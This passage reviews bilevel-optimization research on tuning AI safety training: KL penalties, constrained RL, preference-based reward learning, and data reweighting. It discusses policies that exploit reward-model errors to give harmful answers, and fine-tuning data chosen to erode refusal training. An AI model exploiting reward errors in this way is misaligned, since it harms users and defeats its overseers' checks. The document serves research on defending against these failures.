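One prompt with two possible answers is enough to show the effect of a KL weight β. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores that answer higher by 1. The follower's best response multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(1/β). This raises the answer's probability to 2.7% for β = 1 and to 60% for β = 0.2, so a leader with a harm limit of 5% needs β to be at least about 0.61. But training starts at the reference model and moves slowly at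 first, because the harmful answer is rare. After ten steps of gradient ascent on the log-odds with step size 1, the probability is about 1.1% for both values of β, so a leader who measured harm at that point would see no reason to prefer the higher value.

Several recent studies in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping a quantity such as the number of safety violations below a limit d, choose settings by measuring safety after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tries six values from 0.1 to 1 for a fixed penalty on each violated rule and keeps the value with the fewest violations. For a method that adjusts the penalty during training, it keeps the setting with the fewest violations among those that solve the task. Requiring the agent to solve the task matters because an agent may avoid violations by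 doing nothing.

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tunes first the learning rate and then the cost limit of its comparison methods, and reports that setting the limit too low can hurt performance without improving safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tries values of a safety-bias parameter between 0.6 and 0.9, and finds that reward and cost trade off roughly linearly. Such a sweep shows the leader the available trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how much reward to give up to avoid a violation.

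These sweeps train an agent for each candidate setting, so they can cover only a few values. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) instead tunes hyperparameters by metagradient, another name for a hypergradient. This allows a continuous search, but the result depends on the quality of the gradient.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising a multiplier λ when the cost is above the limit d and lowering it when the cost is below. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with mean cost c, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. Its exact minimizer is therefore zero when the cost is under the limit and jumps to the largest allowed value when the cost is over it. If cost estimates arrive late, the multiplier lags behind the policy.

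The multiplier's step size is therefore one more setting to choose, and *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) finds that results are sensitive to it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, step sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15 gave average returns of 0.607, 0.405, 0.203 and 0 for one cost limit on the large map. Each setting had three runs, and these averages are consistent with three, two, one and none of them solving the task.

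### Learning rates chosen over too short a horizon

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of leaders that judge settings too early. The leader chooses the learning rate, which is the size of each training step, and the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The test problem is a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions with noisy gradients, whose expected loss can be calculated exactly. A greedy leader, which chose settings at each step to minimize the loss one step later, ended with an expected loss of 63.86. A leader that optimized the whole schedule for the loss after 250 steps ended at 4.25. Even the best fixed learning rate and momentum found in the study beat the greedy leader, ending at 42.19.

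The running example's curvatures show why. Suppose noise shifts the target of the skill y1 at random in every step. With step size 1, the skill follows all the noise. With step size 0.1, it averages over many steps, which removes about 95% of the loss from noise, and most of that reduction comes within ten steps. But the safety behaviour then needs about 690 steps to get halfway instead of 69. A leader who looks only a few steps ahead sees the benefit but misses nearly all of this slowdown. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually both present when training a large network. If either is absent, greedy choices are optimal.

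Wu and colleagues then trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a learning rate that decays over time. The leader chose the initial rate and the decay exponent. When it chose them based on the loss after 100 steps, a typical horizon in such work at the time, the exponent was more than 100 times larger than when it used the loss after 20,000 steps. With the larger exponent, the learning rate soon became orders of magnitude too small. When both schedules ran for 20,000 steps, the one chosen at 100 steps ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times higher. The difference in classification error was less drastic, but the network trained on that schedule was still badly undertrained.

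A second experiment adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the rate again shrank quickly. When all five steps used the same batch of data, which removes the noise from the lookahead, the rate instead grew so large that training was unstable.

Wu and colleagues gave their leaders far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure would come from the short horizon and not from poor optimization. In early trials, leaders that optimized less thoroughly sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because improving the leader's optimizer would then make the trained network worse.

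### Settings that change where training ends

Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* that short-horizon bias is mainly a problem for settings like the learning rate, which in a simple problem affects how fast training approaches its end point but not where that point is. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero, and data augmentation, which alters the training examples, change the end point itself. Raghu and colleagues note that earlier studies tuned settings of this second kind over short horizons without observing the bias.

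If they are right, much of safety tuning is more reliable than Wu and colleagues' results suggest, because a KL weight, a cost limit and a safety-loss weight change the solution that training reaches, while a multiplier's step size mainly changes how fast training reaches it.

Raghu and colleagues tested their short-horizon method on a small network trained on rotated digits and then fine-tuned on digits rotated by about 90 degrees. The leader chose the average rotation for the first stage, starting from 45 degrees. The method reached 87.6% accuracy in about 30 minutes, while differentiating through all 1,000 training steps reached 88.0% in about 20 hours. The known best rotation gave 88.3%, and the starting rotation gave 80.1%.

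This is an easy case, because the leader has one control and no evident conflict between goals. A gradient that is much too small still leads to the right rotation if its sign is right. In the running example, x also sets where training ends, but the goals conflict, and stopping the follower after ten steps moved the leader's choice from −0.5 to 0.69. The KL weight fails in the same way when the leader measures harm after ten steps. Both results depend on whether the behaviour that the leader scores has settled by the time of scoring. Raghu and colleagues likewise argue that their first-stage gradient is unbiased because the model should have roughly converged at each leader update, and they allow for a warm-up period to let it converge.

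Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) ran a harder test in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. They tuned learning rate, weight decay and momentum together, usually with gradients that look back five steps, and compared these with gradients that look back further. Their datasets included Energy, Power and Kin8nm, which are small regression datasets (the first two from the UCI collection), and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of clothing images.

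| Data | Training steps | Longer look-back | Leader updates, short / long | Mean test loss, short | Mean test loss, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 200 | 200 | 20 / 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Kin8nm | 200 | 200 | 20 / 30 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Power | 200 | 200 | 20 / 30 | 100 | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 / 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 / 50 | 0.386 | 0.400 |
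| Energy | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 / 30 | 0.93 | 5.2 |

In the short runs, looking back over all of training cut the loss by roughly 40 to 50% on the regression data and made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. In the long Energy runs, the short look-back did much better, but it also made 400 leader updates, compared with 30 for the full look-back, at about one-thirtieth of the computation. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the horizon is one of many factors in choosing a method.

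The regression results are consistent with Raghu and colleagues' argument. On the regression datasets, an existing method that tuned only weight decay did no better than leaving all settings at random values, so the gains from a longer horizon probably came from learning rate and momentum. But Fashion-MNIST showed no clear bias, even though the leader tuned the learning rate there too. A clean test would tune weight decay alone at both horizons, with the same number of leader updates.

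### Followers that are never restarted

Many large studies use a warm start, in which the follower continues training from its current weights after each leader step, as in single-loop methods. If the follower has a single optimum and reaches it each time, its starting point doesn't matter. But a network with more weights than training examples typically has infinitely many optima, and the one it reaches depends on where it started.

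Suppose the follower has two weights, both starting at 0. Its training loss is (w1 − 1)² under setting A and (w2 − 1)² under setting B, and the leader's loss is the sum of the two. If the leader tries A and then B without resetting the weights, the follower moves to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The leader's loss is now 0, so it selects B. But a new follower trained under B ends at (0, 1), which gives the leader a loss of 1.

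Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, found the same effect in dataset distillation. In this task the leader designs a few synthetic examples, the follower trains only on those, and the leader's loss is the follower's loss on the original data. Their first test used two classes of points arranged in concentric rings, with one synthetic point per class. Two points can't convey a circular boundary, but the leader kept moving them while the follower trained without restarts, and over time the points traced the boundary. The follower fitted the whole path and did nearly as well as a network trained on the original data. New networks trained on the final pair of points, or on any earlier pair, did poorly.

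They then distilled 10,000 MNIST digits into one synthetic image with an adjustable label that could mix all ten classes. The leader controlled only 794 numbers, and the follower was a linear classifier. With restarts, the label soon settled on a mixture of three classes. Without them, the leader kept changing the label, so the follower eventually learned all ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for this and related experiments, including two with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Random guessing would give about 10%.

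| Leader's choice | Data | Follower restarted each time | Follower never restarted | New follower trained on the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic image | MNIST | 30.7 | 90.8 | 12.9 |
| One synthetic image | Fashion-MNIST | 33.2 | 88.2 | 7.0 |
| One synthetic image | CIFAR-10 | 17.6 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| Augmentation network | MNIST | 84.9 | 92.8 | 9.2 |
| Augmentation network | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 | 89.5 | 25.3 |
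| Augmentation network | CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 59.3 | 11.1 |

Ten synthetic images did not solve the problem. On MNIST, the follower that was never restarted reached 97.5% accuracy, but a new follower trained on the final images reached 17.1%.

The last three rows show ordinary hyperparameter selection. The leader tuned a network that transforms the follower's 50 training examples, and judged the result on a validation set. The follower never trained on the validation set, but information about it leaked through the leader's successive choices. If the leader's objective were a safety score, the final model could pass even if training again with the published recipe produced an unsafe model. An evaluator would need new test data to support a claim about that particular model and a new training run to support one about the recipe.

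The effect doesn't occur for every hyperparameter. Vicol and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that tuned weight penalties and noise levels, in which a network retrained from scratch did better than the one trained throughout the tuning. They suggest that the type of hyperparameter may explain the difference.

Their results also address which of many optimal answers a follower reaches. With a quadratic loss, a restarted follower ends at the optimum nearest its starting point, while a follower that is never restarted ends at a point that depends on the leader's earlier choices. Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention describes these algorithms. The leader may have many optimal choices too. In one experiment, the leader adjusted 13 training targets so that a model trained on them would fit a single data point. Hypergradients truncated at different lengths all led to solutions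 that fit the point, but shorter truncation gave larger targets, a difference that couldn't be detected from the leader's loss.

### Running the follower for longer than planned

Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023), in *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, later studied what happens when the follower runs for more steps than the leader planned for. For a linear follower and a leader with a quadratic loss, they prove that if the leader has enough free parameters, changing the number of steps can't lower its loss, because it has already chosen those parameters to reach the lowest possible loss at the planned number of steps.

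However, the loss can rise a great deal if training continues past the stopping point. Suppose the leader in the running example has separate controls for skill and safety, and the follower stops after ten steps. The leader sets the safety control to about −10.5 so that y2 passes through −1 at step ten, and the reported loss is 0. If training continues, y2 approaches −10.5 and the loss approaches 134. With a single control, the reported loss was 1.75 and the true loss was 4.35, so the extra control improved the reported loss but made the true loss much worse.

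Ramzi and colleagues found a milder version in deep equilibrium networks, which compute their output by applying a layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. On four tasks, including image classification and text prediction, extra repetitions brought the computation closer to its fixed point, but test performance mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, with no consistent gain. Extra steps did help in meta-learning, where one starting model has to serve many tasks and the leader can't fit them all at once, but the best results still came before convergence. In the simple theory, implicit gradients lead to the same leader's choice as differentiating through the steps, and in an image-classification test they made networks no more stable when the number of steps changed.

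The size of these effects is a poor guide to large models, since it varied widely even between Clarke and colleagues' small datasets. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because they depend on noisy gradients, uneven curvature and multiple optima, which are all common in large networks. Comparing results with a long-run answer is much harder at scale. Vicol and colleagues could restart the follower at every leader step only for linear models and small networks, because each restart took 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. One full run at the final setting is more realistic, and it would have revealed every failure in the warm-start table.

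## Language-model experiments on learning rewards from human preferences

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model (the policy) to produce high-scoring answers, subject to a KL penalty with weight β. The standard assumption is that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

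If people compare a fixed set of answers once, the reward model's data don't depend on the policy, so fitting the reward model and training the policy are ordinary optimization problems solved in turn. Many developers also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers. The reward then affects the data used to evaluate it, because it shapes the policy that produces those answers. This is a bilevel problem with the reward as leader and the policy as follower. Developers usually ignore this dependence and treat each new batch of comparisons as fixed when they refit the reward.

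### The gradient term that the usual pipeline drops

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, derive what this leaves out. Let ν be the reward's parameters, θ*(ν) the policy that is optimal for that reward, and U_ν(τ) the designer's score for a piece of behaviour τ. In preference learning, U_ν is the log-likelihood of a human comparison. The leader maximizes

G(ν) = Σ_τ ρ(τ; θ*(ν)) U_ν(τ),

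where ρ is the probability that the policy produces τ. Both factors depend on ν. Applying the product rule, and writing ∇ρ as ρ∇log ρ, gives

∇G = E[∇U_ν(τ)] + E[U_ν(τ) ∇_ν log ρ(τ; θ*(ν))].

The usual pipeline computes only the first term. In the second term, log ρ is a sum of log-probabilities from the environment and the policy. The environment's don't depend on ν, so only the policy's contribute to the gradient, each adding (dθ*/dν)ᵀ ∇_θ log π. The implicit-gradient formula gives dθ*/dν, with the policy's expected reward as the follower's objective.

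A small example shows how the extra term can distort the learned reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time. The reference model picks each half the time and β = 1, so a policy trained on a reward gap of r picks A with probability σ(r). The policy draws two answers for each comparison, and if they are identical, the preference label is a coin flip. The usual pipeline learns σ(r) = 0.9, which matches people's preferences, but then only 18% of pairs contain both answers. A smaller r would produce more mixed pairs, which the reward model predicts better than coin flips, so the extra term pushes r down. The full objective is highest at σ(r) ≈ 0.75.

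The extra term is therefore the right gradient for this objective, but the objective favours a wrong reward. When the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the usual pipeline can converge to the correct reward without the term. The term could still speed up learning, or help when the reward model can't represent those preferences exactly.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that learned to walk, open a door or press a button, with a program in place of human judges. Averaged over five runs, the method performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the existing methods PEBBLE and SURF. These results suggest that the method learns faster, but they don't show how it would work on a language model.

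The algorithm approximates θ*(ν) with K policy-gradient steps and evaluates the implicit gradient there. Its theorem bounds the average squared hypergradient over T leader steps by a constant divided by T. The theorem lets K grow during training, so it doesn't cover a fixed K. It also assumes exact expectations instead of samples, and that the curvature of the follower's objective is bounded away from zero in every direction. The last assumption fails even for a policy that picks A with probability σ(θ) and earns r when it does. The curvature of its expected reward is rσ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is zero at σ = ½ and approaches zero as the policy approaches its optimum.

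The paper's formula for this curvature also omits a term, the reward times the squared slope of the log-probability. At σ = ½ in the same example, the formula gives −r/8 instead of the correct value, 0. An implementation that follows the formula has a gradient error that longer training won't remove.

### A follower with a closed form

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, need neither a Hessian nor the second copy of the follower that penalty methods train, because a follower with a KL charge can be solved on paper. For a given prompt, the follower maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Define

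π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for r gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the follower's unique best response. If the follower stops at another policy π, its objective is exactly β KL(π‖π*) below its maximum.

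The formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when two answers are compared. The Bradley–Terry likelihood can then be written in terms of the policy alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) maximizes this likelihood on a fixed set of comparisons, by averaging

F = log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]),

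where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and no inner training loop.

The substitution assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the reference model gives every answer some probability, and that the policy can represent π*. It also assumes that the follower is fully optimized, which is true by definition in DPO because any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratios define. This removes the inner error, but the implied reward can still be wrong. The formula describes only a follower with this β and this reference model, so it does not cover someone who fine-tunes the finished model for another purpose.

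SAIL applies the same substitution to answers that the policy itself generates. Its gradient contains the DPO gradient plus

E[F · (∇log π(y_w) + ∇log π(y_l))],

which plays the role of PARL's extra term but requires no Hessian. Ding and colleagues tried three versions. In one, the policy supplies new preference labels for the dataset's answers. In another, it generates new answers and labels them too, and in the third a separate reward model labels the new answers.

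On Qwen1.5-0.5B, trained on 10,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, these versions improved on DPO's win rate by 3.9%, 11.6% and 11.4%, as judged by GPT-4, but took 12%, 86% and 189% more training time. The next table gives results for larger models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose comparisons. Win rates are against the dataset's preferred answers, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions graded out of 10.

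| Model | Training | Reward-model score | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | DPO | 1,637 | 34.2% | 8.44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | SAIL, own labels | 1,473 | 40.9% | 8.15 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | SAIL, own answers and labels | 2,090 | 46.7% | 8.55 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | SAIL, own answers, reward-model labels | 2,495 | 42.3% | 8.37 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | DPO | 1,685 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | SAIL, own labels | 1,675 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
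| Llama-3 (8B) | SAIL, own answers and labels | 2,051 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | SAIL, own answers, reward-model labels | 2,587 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

Generating new answers clearly helped. It is less clear how much the extra gradient term contributed, because the main baseline was DPO on fixed data rather than DPO on newly generated answers. On both models, the version trained with the reward model's labels had the highest reward-model score but a lower win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than the version that labelled its own answers, so the reward model and GPT-4 evidently score answers differently.

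These runs also solved a weakened version of the bilevel problem. The best settings on the small model took only 30 to 40% of the training signal from the new distribution and multiplied the extra gradient by 0.2 or 0.3. Larger values could make training unstable when the policy both wrote and labelled the answers. The main text derives the gradient but does not prove convergence for either the full objective or this mixture.

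### When the language model leads

The order of play can also be reversed, so that the policy leads and the preference model adapts to it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, in this way. A leading policy has less to gain from exploiting an error in the preference model, since the model can adapt to its answers. But STA-RLHF solves the game approximately, with nested gradient updates that *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes as a heuristic with no guarantee of reaching the equilibrium.

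In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the follower revises the leader's answer, and the leader tries to give answers that are hard to improve on. The setup doesn't need a reward, which matters when preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce these preferences. A follower shown A offers C, shown C offers B, and shown B offers A, so every user sees their favourite within three attempts. Three independent draws from the Nash solution, which picks each answer a third of the time, would include a user's favourite only about 70% of the time.

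The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, using a preference model fitted to the same dataset. The leader's answers scored 73% against the original model, 61% against RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and 50% against a method that seeks a Nash equilibrium. The follower's answers scored 80%, 66% and 59% against the same three opponents, and 60.5% against the leader answers they were meant to improve. These scores came from a preference model, so they measure success at the training objective more directly than agreement with people.

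A larger test started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. DPO from the same starting model reached 33.4%. Without the length adjustment, DPO won 40.2% of comparisons, but the leader won only 25.6% and the follower 34.5%. The follower also scored lower than the starting model on following checkable instructions (61.9% against 67.5%).

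All of these runs updated the leader without first solving the follower's problem. Both roles shared one network and were updated together, with the follower's learning rate five times the leader's in the main experiment. The paper proves that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium, but its convergence guarantee applies to an average over training, not the final iterate. The paper also treats the probability of every answer as a separate variable, which no language model does.

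### A worst-case preference distribution

In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), Chu and colleagues keep the language model as leader but replace the follower with an adversary that tampers with the preference data. For each comparison, the gap ξ is the difference in DPO's implied reward between the preferred and rejected answers. The follower can move the gaps by an average distance of up to ε to minimize the average of log σ(ξ), and the leader maximizes this minimum. The main theorem bounds the resulting policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, by 2ε for any such change.

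The exact version of this game adds nothing to DPO, because DPO on the same data already solves it. The slope of log σ is always between 0 and 1, so moving the gaps by ε on average can lower the leader's score by at most ε. The follower can bring the reduction arbitrarily close to ε by moving a tiny share of the gaps very far down. The leader's worst case is therefore the DPO score minus ε, as one of the paper's lemmas states, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The paper's claim that DPO can have much higher regret requires a shift larger than 2ε, which is outside the range of the 2ε bound.

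The regret bound is also flawed because it compares policies on a fixed distribution of gaps, even though the gaps are computed from the policy. With that distribution fixed, the average of log σ(ξ) is the same for every policy, so regret as the paper defines it is always zero. A useful bound would fix the distribution of human comparisons and recompute the gaps for each policy.

Even taken at face value, the bound doesn't survive the practical algorithm unchanged. That algorithm, SSAPO, replaces the curve −log σ with K straight tangents, solves the follower's problem separately in small groups of comparisons, and stops within some tolerance. The appendix proves a regret bound of

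2ε + 2(Δ + d + η),

where Δ, d and η are the errors from the tangents, the grouping and the tolerance. This is of order ε only if all three errors are. The recommended settings are K = 6 and ε = 0.01. If the gaps lie between −2 and 2, even the best placement of six tangents leaves Δ at about 0.01, which already doubles the bound. The tangents lie below the true loss, and grouping restricts the follower's options, so both make the computed worst case too mild. The proof also assumes that the leader fully optimizes the approximate problem.

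The published algorithm might not use the follower's answer. It splits each comparison's weight among the K tangents in shares that must add up to 1, then multiplies that comparison's loss by the sum of its shares. Every weight is therefore 1, and the update is ordinary DPO on self-labelled data for any ε. An optional penalty described in the text pulls the gaps toward the follower's choice, so the follower's answer could affect the update if the experiments used it.

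In those experiments, Mistral-7B started from 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback and labelled further data itself in three rounds. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate reached 24.4%, compared with 15.4% for SPA (an earlier self-labelling method) and 9.0% for DPO trained on the 2,000 comparisons alone. Its MT-Bench score was 6.68, slightly below SPA and DPO. Llama-3-8B reached 33.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.9% for SPA.

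Robustness probably does not explain these gains. Mistral still reached a win rate of 19.8% with ε = 0, which removes the adversary. Using seven tangents instead of six should make the follower more accurate, but it lowered the win rate from 23.2% to 19.1%, nearly as large a change as removing the adversary. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to solver instability.

They also flipped a quarter of the 2,000 human labels. Mistral's unadjusted win rate fell from 31.9% to 18.5%, while Llama's rose from 40.1% to 46.7%. They interpreted Mistral's drop as consistent with the bound and Llama's gain as a benefit of regularization. But flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the average gap on those comparisons, which is a shift of more than 0.01 unless the average gap was below 0.02. The test therefore probably lies far outside the guarantee.

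### Small reward errors and badly misaligned policies

All the methods so far concern how well someone solves the game. Separately, an accurate reward model need not lead to a safe policy once the follower is fully optimized, and the closed form shows why.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001. The true reward is −1 for that answer and 0 for all others, but the reward model assigns it +1 and scores the others correctly. The reward error averages only 0.0002 over the reference model's answers, and the reward model ranks about one comparison in 5,000 incorrectly. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so it gives that answer 69% of the time.

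More generally, the trained policy gives most of its probability to a rare answer with reference probability p once the answer's learned advantage exceeds about β log(1/p). As p shrinks, this threshold rises slowly, while the answer's contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to p. So for any fixed β, if learned rewards can be arbitrarily large, a positive average error on the reference model's answers, however small, does not rule out a harmful policy.

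This is a worst-case result that requires three conditions. The average error has to leave some answers nearly unchecked, the reward model has to overrate a harmful one among them, and the policy has to be optimized strongly enough to find it. Several replies each address one of these conditions.

Better coverage can restore a useful guarantee for a short list of actions, but not for ordinary text. If every answer has probability at least p_min in the data used to measure the error, an average error of e means that no single reward is wrong by more than e/p_min. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then gets at most 2e/p_min less true reward than the best possible policy. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability ½ has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

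A stronger KL penalty is more practical. If the learned rewards span a range of at most R, the optimal policy's probability of giving any answer is at most e^(R/β) times the reference model's. In the example, R = 1, and raising β to 0.2 limits the probability of the harmful answer to about 1.5%. The same limit applies to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so the policy also learns less. The proof covers only the exact optimum, and using the limit requires a reliable estimate of how often the reference model gives harmful answers.

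Collecting comparisons from the trained policy addresses the problem most directly. Once the harmful answer makes up 69% of the policy's output, human judges will see it almost immediately and can correct the reward if they recognize the harm. This is a good argument for the repeated pipeline, with or without PARL's extra gradient term. The pipeline still gives no guarantee, because each refitted reward can overrate something new, and judges don't check the policy trained after the last round of comparisons.

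Optimization systematically favours answers that the reward model overrates, as Formenti and colleagues argue, so it doesn't sample the model's errors at random. We therefore can't assume that these errors will rarely fall in the worst place, as random errors plausibly would, even though reward models are not built by adversaries.

### A game that searches for the errors

Formenti and colleagues use this tendency to find errors before a policy exploits them. They train five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback and treat the variance of their predictions as a sign that the models may be wrong. The leader generates an answer that should leave little room for disagreement. The follower is given that answer and generates an alternative on which the five models disagree as much as possible. People could then label the resulting comparisons and retrain the preference models on them.

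They prove that the final iterate converges to the unique equilibrium at a geometric rate for a finite table of prompts and answers, when both players are penalized for moving away from their reference models. The result requires the follower to learn faster than the leader. They also give an exact expression for the error that results when the follower has not reached its best response. If ω is the follower's current strategy, ω* its best response and τ its KL weight, the leader underestimates the follower's value by τ KL(ω‖ω*). This is the earlier identity for a KL-regularized follower with different symbols. As with any under-solved adversary, the leader's answers look more robust than they are. One can compute this error for a small table, but finding ω* for a language model would require a sum over every possible answer.

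The experiments used language models trained on sampled batches, which the theorem doesn't cover. Early runs were often unstable, and the team had to increase the follower's relative learning rate gradually. The team used a language model to judge which preferences were correct.

Disagreement among the five models predicted error moderately well. Their average prediction matched the judge on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. Disagreement can't reveal errors that all five models share.

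On new prompts, the trained pair of policies raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The researchers flagged comparisons whose variance was high enough to rank in the top 10% for the untrained pair. Training raised the share of comparisons that were flagged from 10.0% to 33.7%, and the share that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%.

The trained pair therefore finds about twice as many flagged errors per generated comparison. But labelling comparisons takes much more human effort than generating them, and only about 30% of the trained pair's flagged comparisons were errors, while the figures for the untrained pair imply roughly 44%. Over all comparisons, the error rate was also lower for the trained pair (19.4%) than for the untrained pair (34.3%). A team with a fixed labelling budget might find more errors by sampling many answers from the original models and labelling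 only those with high variance. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether retraining on the errors their game finds would make the preference models harder to exploit.

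## Language-model experiments on reweighting training data for safety

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on new data to improve it at some task, and this can weaken its safety training even if nobody intends harm. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary dialogue summaries. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse, rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Several teams therefore treat data selection as a bilevel reweighting problem, with a trusted safe set as the leader's validation data.

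### How SEAL learns its weights

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, gave the problem the form that later studies adopt:

minimize (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(θ*(ω); sᵢ) over ω,

where θ*(ω) minimizes (1/N) Σⱼ σⱼ(ω) ℓ(θ; zⱼ).

Here s₁ to s_M are the safe examples, z₁ to z_N are the candidate fine-tuning examples, and ℓ is the model's average loss per token on an example's answer. The leader chooses one number ωⱼ per candidate, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights σⱼ that add up to 1.

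SEAL replaces this with a penalized problem over both ω and θ:

minimize (1 − γ) · safe loss + γ · (weighted loss − lowest possible weighted loss).

In this version γ lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty parameter of the earlier theory corresponds to γ/(1 − γ). The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start two copies of the safety-trained model, θ and θ̂.
2. Draw a safe example s and a candidate zⱼ.
3. Update θ by a gradient step on (1 − γ)ℓ(θ; s) + γσⱼℓ(θ; zⱼ).
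4. Update θ̂ by a gradient step on σⱼℓ(θ̂; zⱼ) alone.
5. Change ω by −α[ℓ(θ; zⱼ) − ℓ(θ̂; zⱼ)]∇σⱼ, where α is a step size. If θ fits the candidate worse than θ̂ does, the candidate probably conflicts with the safe data, so its weight falls.
6. Repeat, raising γ after each pass through the data. Then keep the highest-ranked candidates and fine-tune a model on them in the ordinary way.

The main experiments used a variant that saves memory by dropping θ̂. It assumes that a large model could fit every candidate almost perfectly, which makes the lowest possible weighted loss zero. Step 5 then uses ℓ(θ; zⱼ) alone, and on average a candidate loses weight if its loss exceeds the weighted average. Without θ̂, the selector can't distinguish a candidate that conflicts with the safe data from one that is hard to predict.

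If, as assumed, some model fits every candidate perfectly, the same models are optimal for any positive weights, so reweighting makes no difference to a fully trained follower. The weights can then matter only because training stops early or because SEAL drops the lowest-ranked candidates entirely.

### What the tests of SEAL found

The main test used a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca collection and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from red-teaming. The safe set was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. Each selection method kept 80% of the mixture. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mixture, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. HH consists of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and HEx-PHI consists of harmful requests.

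| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR (matches word patterns in the safe set) | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr (adds 2–3% safety examples) | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
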